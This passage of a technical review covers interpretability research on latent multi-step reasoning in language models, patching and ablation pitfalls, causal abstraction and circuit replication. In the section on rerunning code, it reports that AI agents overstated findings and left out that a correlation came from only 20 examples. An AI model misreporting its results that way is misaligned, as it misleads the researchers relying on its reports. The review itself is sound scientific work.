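Most of what distinguishes "China" from other countries in the residual stream has little direct effect on the answer. A probe could identify the country perfectly from that part of the stream and still show almost nothing about how the model gets to its answer.

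### 21, then 42, then 49

The clearest evidence for more than two steps comes from arithmetic. Opus 4.5 correctly completes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49, without writing out any intermediate steps. Under the Jacobian lens, none of the values 21, 42 and 49 appears in the first third of the network. All three then rise in the ranking together until they separate at around layer 71 (layer numbers are again percentages of the model's depth), where 21 reaches first place. The value 42 reaches first place about eight layers later, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

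Gurnee and colleagues checked these depths with a patch that doesn't use the lens. To replace 21 with 30, for instance, the method averages the stream over many prompts whose first result is 30, subtracts the average over prompts whose first result is 21, and adds the difference to the stream at a single layer. If the model is about to use that result, it should now answer $30 \times 2 + 7 = 67$. Patches to the first result changed the answer at around layer 71 but had no effect much earlier or later. Patches to the second result worked at around layer 79, and patches to the final answer worked only in the last few layers. A patch to 21 presumably fails at layer 90 because the model has already doubled 21 to get 42.

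This is hard to describe as sharpening one guess, because 21 is not a rough version of 49 in the way that "about fifty" is. Further swaps, on Sonnet 4.5, support the same conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is $63 + 7$. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. The same number led to different answers depending on which result it replaced, so later layers must have done the remaining arithmetic on it. The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70, or $21 \times 3 + 7$.

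The model may still refine concepts within a step. When the researchers broke Sonnet's vectors down into lens directions, the directions they grouped with 21 included those for 26, 29 and the word fragment "twent". They suggest that a concept can look like a similar but incorrect one while it is still forming. If so, the model narrows the first result down to 21 before using it, and the refinement view would correctly describe each step but not the whole calculation.

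The lens shows much less about how the model adds 4 and 17. Swapping either number had almost no effect, so this addition apparently takes place outside the lens's directions. The layer boundaries between steps are also approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so the steps that produce 21 and 42 are only about two samples apart.

### Concepts that are readable but unused

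The arithmetic results could suggest that whatever the Jacobian lens shows, the model uses. Another experiment in the paper contradicts this. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language that was obvious from the text but never named, and set four tasks for each. While the model read the question, they swapped the lens's direction for the passage's language with that of another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

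| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Check whether the passage, which now contains a French sentence, switches language | Yes | Yes |

The language's name was readable about equally often in all four tasks, so the readouts alone could not have shown which ones the swap would affect. Across the eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required naming the language or working something out from it, but it hardly affected the continuations or the detection of foreign sentences.

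The model needs information about a passage's language to continue the passage in that language. It probably gets this information from somewhere other than the swapped representation, perhaps from the words of the passage, since the swap covered only the tokens of the question. The result therefore shows only that the model didn't need this representation for the task.

Information can also be used without being readable. To break lines at the right place, a model has to track their length. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties left the breaks where they were. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F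 to S. They found this pattern across eleven passages.

A model can also use a concept differently at different depths. Each of 63 prompts included a sentence that implied something without naming it. For example, croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower imply France. Removing the lens direction for "France" between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the model was asked to name a country the sentence was *not* about, the same removal made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. Removing the direction between layers 75 and 92 made it less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

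Removing "France" from the earlier layers didn't make the model worse at naming the country, which is evidence against the idea that later layers refine the earlier "France". The model may have rebuilt the concept from the clues in the sentence, but then the later "France" didn't depend on the earlier one. The earlier one seems instead to help the model avoid the word.

Predicting most ordinary text seems to depend little on the concepts the lens reads out. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to almost zero. Multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected, and predictions on most tokens of ordinary text changed much less than on the two-step questions. Performance on grade-school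 maths problems fell less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then write down its intermediate results. The idea that concepts pass through the layers may therefore describe how models answer two-step questions, such as the riddle about spiders, much better than how they predict a typical sentence.

### One swap for many questions

If later layers treat "France" as a country, the same swap should work for any question about it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They used four such questions for each of four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with 12 swaps per question, or 192 in total. These prompts name the concept, so the test measures how widely the model uses a concept rather than whether it can infer one.

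The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of the 192 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Success at normal strength varied widely by category. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original word.

Swaps mostly failed when the lens direction for the original word was only weakly present in the stream. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either the model handles small numbers outside the lens's directions, or the directions for those words don't match how it represents the numbers. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. The 70 percent success rate on two-step questions may underestimate how often the model uses the unspoken concept, because some of the failures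 could come from errors in the lens.

### The replication on Qwen

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can only repeat these experiments on other models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers repeated them on Qwen 3.6 27B for his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). This is the same work mentioned in the discussion of lenses.

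Nanda considers two alternatives to two-step reasoning. The vectors for France and Paris may be similar, so that changing one partly changes the other. Or the model might get a general "Frenchness" from the word "champagne" and "capital city" from the rest of the prompt, then add the two to get "Paris" without ever working out the country.

A small calculation shows how well the adding account can imitate a successful swap. Let $f$, $i$, $k$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for French, Italian, country and capital. The four words are then

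$$\text{France} = f + k \qquad \text{Italy} = i + k \qquad \text{Paris} = f + c \qquad \text{Rome} = i + c$$

Suppose the stream contains only $f + c$, so the model has reached "Paris" without first representing "France". The swap procedure still finds $\tfrac{2}{3}$ of a unit of "France" and $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ of "Italy", because "France" and "Paris" share $f$. Exchanging the two amounts adds $\text{Italy} - \text{France} = i - f$ to the stream, which turns $f + c$ into $i + c$. The model now answers "Rome", just as it would if it had looked up Italy's capital.

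Swapping "Paris" for "Rome" directly would have the same result, so on this account both swaps should work equally well at the same depths. Nanda thinks the comparison on Sonnet 4.5 makes both alternatives unlikely, because the intermediate swap was clearly more effective in the layers before the model had its answer. He finds the arithmetic results especially convincing because a method that doesn't use the lens identified the same layers.

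On Qwen, however, the two swaps were about equally effective in some prompts, and on the two-step questions as a whole, swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate". Nanda suspects that his team's questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related in the way the adding account requires. The team also failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, which he thinks could be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. They did replicate the results for questions in other languages and for misspelled words.

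Nanda still thinks that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. His explanations for the failures are reasonable, but nobody has tested them. So far, there is good evidence that Claude finds the country before the capital, but no such evidence for the one open model on which anyone has repeated the comparison.

### Hidden reasoning in other studies

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in the training data that a model can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions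 whose subject and answer might have appeared together in that data.

Another way to rule out memorized answers is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models that didn't write out their reasoning failed to combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models can evidently reason in two steps within a single run, but only with some of the facts they know.

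Models also differ greatly in this ability. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent. A study of a model that can't do the task will find no intermediate steps, even if stronger models take them.

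When researchers have looked inside models answering two-step questions, they have found that the intermediate answer appears before the final one. In the model studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the intermediate answer was readable by layer 5 at the word that specifies the first step. The signal for the final answer began to rise after that layer, at the word that specifies the second step. This order is what we would expect if the model computes in steps, but the evidence comes from readouts, which don't show whether later layers use the intermediate answer.

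*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) offers causal evidence from models that handle images as well as text. Researchers showed a model a Canadian flag and asked about the region that contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After they changed the parts of its internal state related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such questions, changing the country alone could redirect the answer, but changing the capital too gave better control. This suggests that changing the country in the model's internal state doesn't always change the capital.

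When a question takes more steps, the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine two to four facts, using only those that GPT-J 6B or Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They read a vector by copying it into a different prompt and looking at the text the model then generated. On four-step questions in Llama, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question, while the first intermediate answer was first readable at layer 5.6, at the question's subject. They found no such reversal on two-step questions.

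Liu and colleagues propose that when a model answers a long question, its early layers recall many related facts, possibly including the answer, and attention in deeper layers selects what is needed. They conclude that models don't work through such questions one step at a time. In a patching experiment, corrupting vectors in the early layers lowered the probability of the right answer, which fits their account.

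The reversal is weaker evidence. False alarms can make a word seem to appear at an earlier layer than it does, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives noisy text in early layers. The reversal on four-step questions remained after they filtered the output. But an answer such as a continent or a common language could still appear early because it is an easy guess. If so, the model could guess the answer at layer 4 and still need the intermediate results to confirm it. Testing this would require swapping the first intermediate answer at layer 6 and checking whether the final answer changes.

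### Why harder problems may not seem to use more depth

The ordered results in Opus 4.5 seem to contradict the finding by Csordás and colleagues that problems with more steps don't use more of a network's depth. But the studies used different models, tasks and measures:

| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 4.5 models | Two-step questions and a sum, answered immediately | Depth at which changing one result changes the answer | Later results take effect deeper in the network |
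| Csordás and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 | Maths problems and questions with several facts | Effect of skipping each layer on later tokens | No increase in depth with difficulty |
| Hu and colleagues | Models based on Qwen 2.5 | Sentence completion and two levels of maths | Several measures of depth, averaged over answer tokens | No clear change with difficulty |
| *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* | Several families, up to 14 billion parameters | Chains of two to ten family relations, with one-token answers | Layer at which the answer appears | Some larger models need more layers for longer chains |

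The most important difference between the studies is probably what they measure. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues counts only a layer's effect on later tokens. In Opus 4.5, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Steps at that token can't affect later tokens until the model has produced its answer, so the depth score would mostly miss them.

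The average layer can also stay the same when the number of steps changes. If a model carries out a two-step problem at layers 70 and 90 and a four-step problem at layers 65, 75, 85 and 95, the average is 80 in both cases. A model can therefore compute in steps without using more depth for harder problems, as long as it fits the extra steps into the same part of the network.

The results also depend on the task. In studies that average over all the tokens of an answer, a harder problem may just lead to a longer answer, with each token needing no more layers than before. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had to compute the sum in a single pass through its layers.

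These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. When Csordás and colleagues erased the vectors of single tokens in an arithmetic problem, all the numbers stopped mattering about halfway through Llama 3.1 8B. Llama could have copied every number to the last token by then and done the steps there, which the test would miss. But when Gurnee and colleagues traced which parts of Sonnet 4.5's stream contributed to 49, the token "7" still had a strong influence in the late layers, as one would expect if the model fetches the number only when it needs it. The two models may differ, perhaps because Llama 3.1 8B is less able to do such sums without writing out the steps.

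### An experiment that could decide

The most useful experiment would apply both kinds of measurement to the same open model and the same problems. The problems should have one-token answers that the model gets right immediately, and they should differ in how many steps must happen one after another. Two expressions with the same four numbers would work well:

- $(a + b) \times c + d$ needs three steps in a row.
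- $(a + b) \times (c + d)$ also has three operations, but the two additions can happen at the same time, so two steps in a row are enough.

If the model computes in steps, patching each of the three results in the first expression should change the answer at a different depth, as it did in Opus 4.5. In the second expression, patching either sum should change the answer at about the same depth, and patching the product should change it at a later layer. If the model improves a single guess, there should be no separate depth at which patching the sums changes the answer.

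Researchers would then calculate the depth score for the same prompts, once as Csordás and colleagues define it and once including each layer's effect on the last token. If the patches worked in order while the original score stayed flat, a limitation of the score would explain the null result. If the patches showed no order either, even though the model got the sums right, Claude and the open model would calculate differently, and researchers couldn't use results from one as evidence about the other.

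## When interventions give the wrong answer

The best evidence that Claude finds a country before its capital comes from changing the country and watching the answer change. Such experiments are more convincing than readouts, but they can also mislead. An intervention can hide work that a layer does, or create an effect that doesn't exist in the unmodified model.

### Layers that make up for a missing one

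*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, in two ways. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit, or score, of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with one it produced on another prompt and let all later layers react.

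The total effect of removing a layer should be larger than the layer's own contribution, because the removal may also disrupt layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, after the attention output in layer 18 was removed, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Some feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

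Suppose that a layer adds 2 to the score of "Paris", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. At least two mechanisms would produce these numbers:

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own contribution | 2 | 2 |
| A later component, in a normal run | −1.5 | 0 |
| The same component, after the removal | 0 | 1.5 |
| Combined contribution, normal run | 0.5 | 2 |
| Combined contribution, after the removal | 0 | 1.5 |
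| Measured drop | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With erasure, 0.5 logits is a fair measure of the layer's net effect, because the later component always cancels the other 1.5. With backup, the layer supplied all 2 logits in the normal run, so the ablation understates its contribution by a factor of four. Researchers can tell the two apart by measuring the later component's contribution in the normal run, which is −1.5 logits with erasure and 0 with backup.

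In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, while models processed ordinary text. Later components compensated in several families of models, but only partly and very unevenly. For the same head, they could compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and for more than the head's original contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

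Some of the repair doesn't involve any later component. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

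Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the score is 10, the head contributed 2 and $S/S'$ is 1.05, the score changes by $0.05 \times 10 - 1.05 \times 2 = -1.6$. Rescaling alone restores the other 0.4 of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

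Much of the rest comes from a few neurons that erase less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward network often made up for at least a tenth of a head's effect. In a smaller model, the neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

Nobody knows why models self-repair. An early guess was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but Chinchilla self-repairs and was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda point out that iterative inference would predict self-repair. On this account, when several heads can do the same job, the earliest one does it and signals that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job. They found supporting evidence in heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But when heads that do basic copying are removed,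 other heads don't seem to compensate.

Skipping a middle layer barely changes the output of many models, but because of self-repair, this shows only that the model can work without the layer, not that the layer does little when present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such compensation as a case of overdetermination. Rushing and Nanda still expect ablations to find the important components, because the repair is partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, though borderline components may be misclassified.

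Claims about intermediate concepts are harder to test by removing features. McGrath and colleagues measured only contributions to the answer's score, leaving open whether later layers also rebuild a missing feature. If they do, removing "European country" at layer 12 could leave "France" intact at layer 22, even though "France" normally depends on it.

### Layers that undo the previous layer

Erasure also happens in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the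 network, and it didn't appear between layers further apart.

To test whether the second layer reacts to the first, the researchers changed the strength of the first layer's addition in the second layer's input. When they doubled it, the second layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the second layer often wrote partly in the missing direction, much as in self-repair. The correction was also selective, cancelling some directions almost completely and strengthening others.

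Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate concepts and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this explanation. Even if it is wrong, the next layer may delete a concept that a lens shows at one layer, and a chart of successive readouts would present that concept as a stage in the model's reasoning. GPT-2, which researchers have used for many layer experiments, is one of the two model families without the effect, so results from it may not hold for other models.

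### What to put in place of a removed component

The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement. Suppose that a head writes 14 on prompts about France and 10 on almost all others. On a France prompt, there are three common ways to remove its contribution:

- Zeroing changes the value by −14. This also removes the constant 10 that later layers always receive, and the model may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with France.
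- Averaging changes it by about −4, which isolates what is special about this prompt. But an average can be a value that never occurs. A head that writes either 0 or 10 has an average of 5.
- Resampling inserts the head's value from another prompt. The head really does produce this value, but it may not fit the rest of the current prompt, and the result depends on which prompt supplied it. McGrath and colleagues therefore used 15 replacement prompts.

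Rushing and Nanda compared resampling, averaging and zeroing on a head in Pythia 160M, using the tokens where it contributed most. Rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 91 percent of these tokens after resampling, 99 percent after averaging and 100 percent after zeroing. With another head in the last layer, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head had been raising it. For this reason, Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zeroing or holding the rescaling fixed.

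### States the model never reaches

Even a value taken from a real prompt can create a combination that never occurs normally. Suppose that two numbers in the stream are always (1, 1) for France and (−1, −1) for Italy. Patching only the first number from an Italian prompt into a French one gives (−1, 1), which no prompt produces. If later layers read only the first number, the mismatch doesn't matter. But suppose some neuron is active only when the two numbers differ, and its output makes "Rome" more likely. The patch then changes the answer through a neuron that is inactive in every normal run.

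*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often move a model outside its natural range of states. It distinguishes between harmless and pernicious divergence. We can't tell which has occurred from the output alone, because the model's answer changes to the intended one, such as "Rome", in both cases.

One practical check, in the software library *reward-lens* (2026), measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the natural ones:

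$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the natural activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. By default, the library flags activations with $D$ above 2 and labels them pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. But for normally distributed activations with $d$ dimensions, $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{d}$, or 28 for a vector of 768 numbers, so the first threshold would flag nearly every natural activation too. A patch of the right mechanism would also produce a large effect. The check is more useful for comparing patched activations with held-out natural ones than for deciding whether a patch is valid.

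To test such detectors, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by making small edits to a pretrained model. The edits add pathways that do nothing on the benchmark's prompts, so an intervention that succeeds through one of them has used the wrong mechanism.

### A direction that works through an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how easily a search can find such a pathway. A patch along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activation $h_B$ of one prompt to

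$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

where $h_A$ is the activation of another prompt. For the patch to change the answer, $v$ must differ between the prompts and must be able to affect the output. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. One is disconnected, which means that it differs between the prompts but nothing later reads it. The other is dormant, which means that later layers would respond to it, but it doesn't vary. Their sum has both properties.

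In the paper's toy network, an input $x$ produces three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network copies its input through the third value. Take $x = 1$ and patch in values from $x = 5$. Patching the third value gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The second patch looks just as successful, although it changes the output through the second value, which is always 0 in normal runs, and leaves the third value untouched.

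The researchers then looked for this in GPT-2 small. They used a task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part.

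Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction inside that feed-forward network and one in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

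| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its part that the relevant later steps can read | 14% | 128% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 124% |

In the residual stream, all three patches agree. In the feed-forward network, most of the patch's effect depends on a part of the direction that doesn't influence the network's output, and replacing the whole vector slightly helps the model. The network has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no influence on its output. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing this network's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of something the network learned.

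Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most feed-forward networks between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. A researcher who searched layer by layer for where a model uses "France" could then wrongly conclude that many layers use it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, point out that the test also rejects correct directions. In the toy network, the third value carries the signal. But part of that direction has no effect on the output, since adding 2 to the third value and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test also labels the correct direction an illusion.

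Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can be large even when a patch has little effect. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about 50 percent, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return the other prompt's answer.

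The first objection is correct for the toy network, and the original paper concedes that rotating the hidden values would swap the roles of the good and bad directions. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix the contents of separate components. The 4.2 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks, since several components usually share a signal and intervening on one alone rarely changes the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the information about position in the residual stream and hardly any in the feed-forward network, so the two sides agree on where it is. An unread part isn't enough to discredit a direction, but researchers should be suspicious when intervening on a direction works and intervening on the whole vector doesn't.

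### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search is part of a wider approach called causal abstraction. Under this approach, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same results as changing the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, warns against "just-so" stories.

A researcher picks an algorithm, such as "find the country, then name its capital", and trains an alignment map $\phi$ that translates a layer's vector into new coordinates, some of which stand for the country. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two prompts, translates back with $\phi^{-1}$ and runs the rest of the model. The score is the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

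Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs lead to different vectors at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some vector that would produce it.
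4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each vector identifies its prompt. An unrestricted map can therefore identify both prompts in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and convert the combination into a vector that makes the network give that answer.

The fifth condition excludes random networks that can't do the task, but in experiments on the task with Mary and John, a flexible map aligned an algorithm perfectly even with Pythia models whose weights were still random. On a different task, in a small three-layer network, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at the earlier ones, but with nonlinear maps the difference between the layers disappeared. The apparent location of the variable therefore depended on the map, and a researcher who used only linear maps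 might have concluded that the network had finished using the variable by the third layer.

Restricting the maps to linear ones makes it possible again for an explanation to fail. A linear map can rotate the vector but can't look up prompts. On Pythia 410M, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the restriction is only justified if models store the relevant concepts as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that had turned out to be nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of nonlinear encoding in other networks and see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

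Linear maps can also give the wrong answer. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some of them connect causally unrelated features, producing an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps.

Testing on new data helps, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on unseen inputs. But the flexible maps in the experiments did well on held-out examples of the same task, so the new data should be of a different kind. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions may not show where in the network each variable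 is.

### Testing a claim about order

Suppose someone claims that the champagne model has the country by layer 22 and that later layers use it to find the capital by layer 36. No single intervention would establish this, but five together would rule out most of the errors above:

1. Find the direction for the country with a linear method, then test it on new countries and differently worded questions. Run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search does as well there, it is too flexible.
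2. Patch the residual stream rather than the inside of a feed-forward network, use values from real prompts, and compare the patched vectors with natural ones. Patch the whole vector too. If one direction changes "Paris" to "Rome" and the whole vector doesn't, the direction probably works through an idle pathway.
3. Patch the country and the capital separately at every layer. As with the arithmetic patches on Opus 4.5, the first patch should stop working at about the depth where the second one starts to. An accidental pathway would have no particular reason to produce this pattern.
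4. Change the country at layer 22 while holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. The answer should stay "Paris", because no layer can look up the new capital. If it becomes "Rome" anyway, the patch inserted the capital along with the country.
5. Remove "France" at layer 22 and check whether it returns at later layers. If it does, remove it there as well before concluding that the model doesn't need it. Repeat the removal with averaged and resampled values, and don't rely on an effect that appears only with zeroing.

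## Whether circuit explanations replicate

A claim about order could pass all five of these tests and still depend on the prompts and settings the researchers happened to choose. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for circuits.

Someone who doubts a published circuit can rerun the original code on the original data, apply the same method to new data, or keep the data and make other analytic choices that are just as defensible. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If the code fixes its random numbers, for instance, rerunning it should return the same circuit every time, even if that circuit depends on a few unusual prompts. (The replications of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 and Qwen changed the model itself, which is a harder test.)

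### From edge scores to a circuit

An edge connects one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the three inputs of each attention head count separately. Most automated methods choose among them by scoring each edge on each prompt, averaging the scores, and applying a threshold.

Scoring requires a second, corrupted prompt with a different right answer. If the task is to choose between a singular and a plural verb, "The book on the table" might go with "The books on the table". The exact score of an edge $e$ is

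$$S(e) = M(\text{original prompt, with } e \text{ carrying its corrupted value}) - M(\text{original prompt})$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Exact scores for 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of GPT-2 small, so researchers usually estimate them. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the gradient of $M$, which amounts to extrapolating in a straight line from a tiny change. A refined version averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

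The method then averages each edge's scores over all the prompts, keeps the edges with the largest averages, and drops any that connect to nothing. To check the result, researchers run the model with every other edge held at its corrupted value. A common measure is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{change in } M \text{ between the two prompts, circuit only}}{\text{change in } M \text{ between the two prompts, full model}}$$

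Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's preference divided by the change in the full model's, so a perfect circuit scores 1. The ratio is unreliable on prompts where the full model's preference barely changes. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most extreme scores on single prompts come from such small changes in the full model, not from a missing part of the circuit.

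To compare two circuits, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard index of their edges, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of different edges in the two circuits combined. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 12, they contain $20 + 20 - 12 = 28$ different edges, so the index is only $12/28 \approx 0.43$, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other.

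### Rerunning the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an automated evaluator on Anthropic's Claude Code and gave it the reports, code and data of 30 interpretability projects. Eighty percent of the projects failed the check for statistical significance, more than failed any other check. It required error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results.

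Only ten of the projects were published human work, including the study of forgotten chess puzzles by Sandmann and colleagues. AI agents produced the other twenty. All twenty failed the item, as did four of the ten human projects, so the 80 percent failure rate comes mostly from the AI agents' projects.

More than 90 percent of the projects also failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure overstates the problem, because the checklist counted redundant code as a failure, and human experts agreed with the evaluator about redundancy less than half the time. But some of the failures were serious. One agent claimed strong support for the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. One human project lacked the code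 for two analyses in its paper, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

Rerunning code can expose errors like these. It can't show whether a correctly computed circuit would change with different prompts.

### Repeating the search on new data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B, and the version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions. They used three standard tasks, which were the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement, and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

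One study first calculated exact edge scores on GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. When the scores were estimated with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

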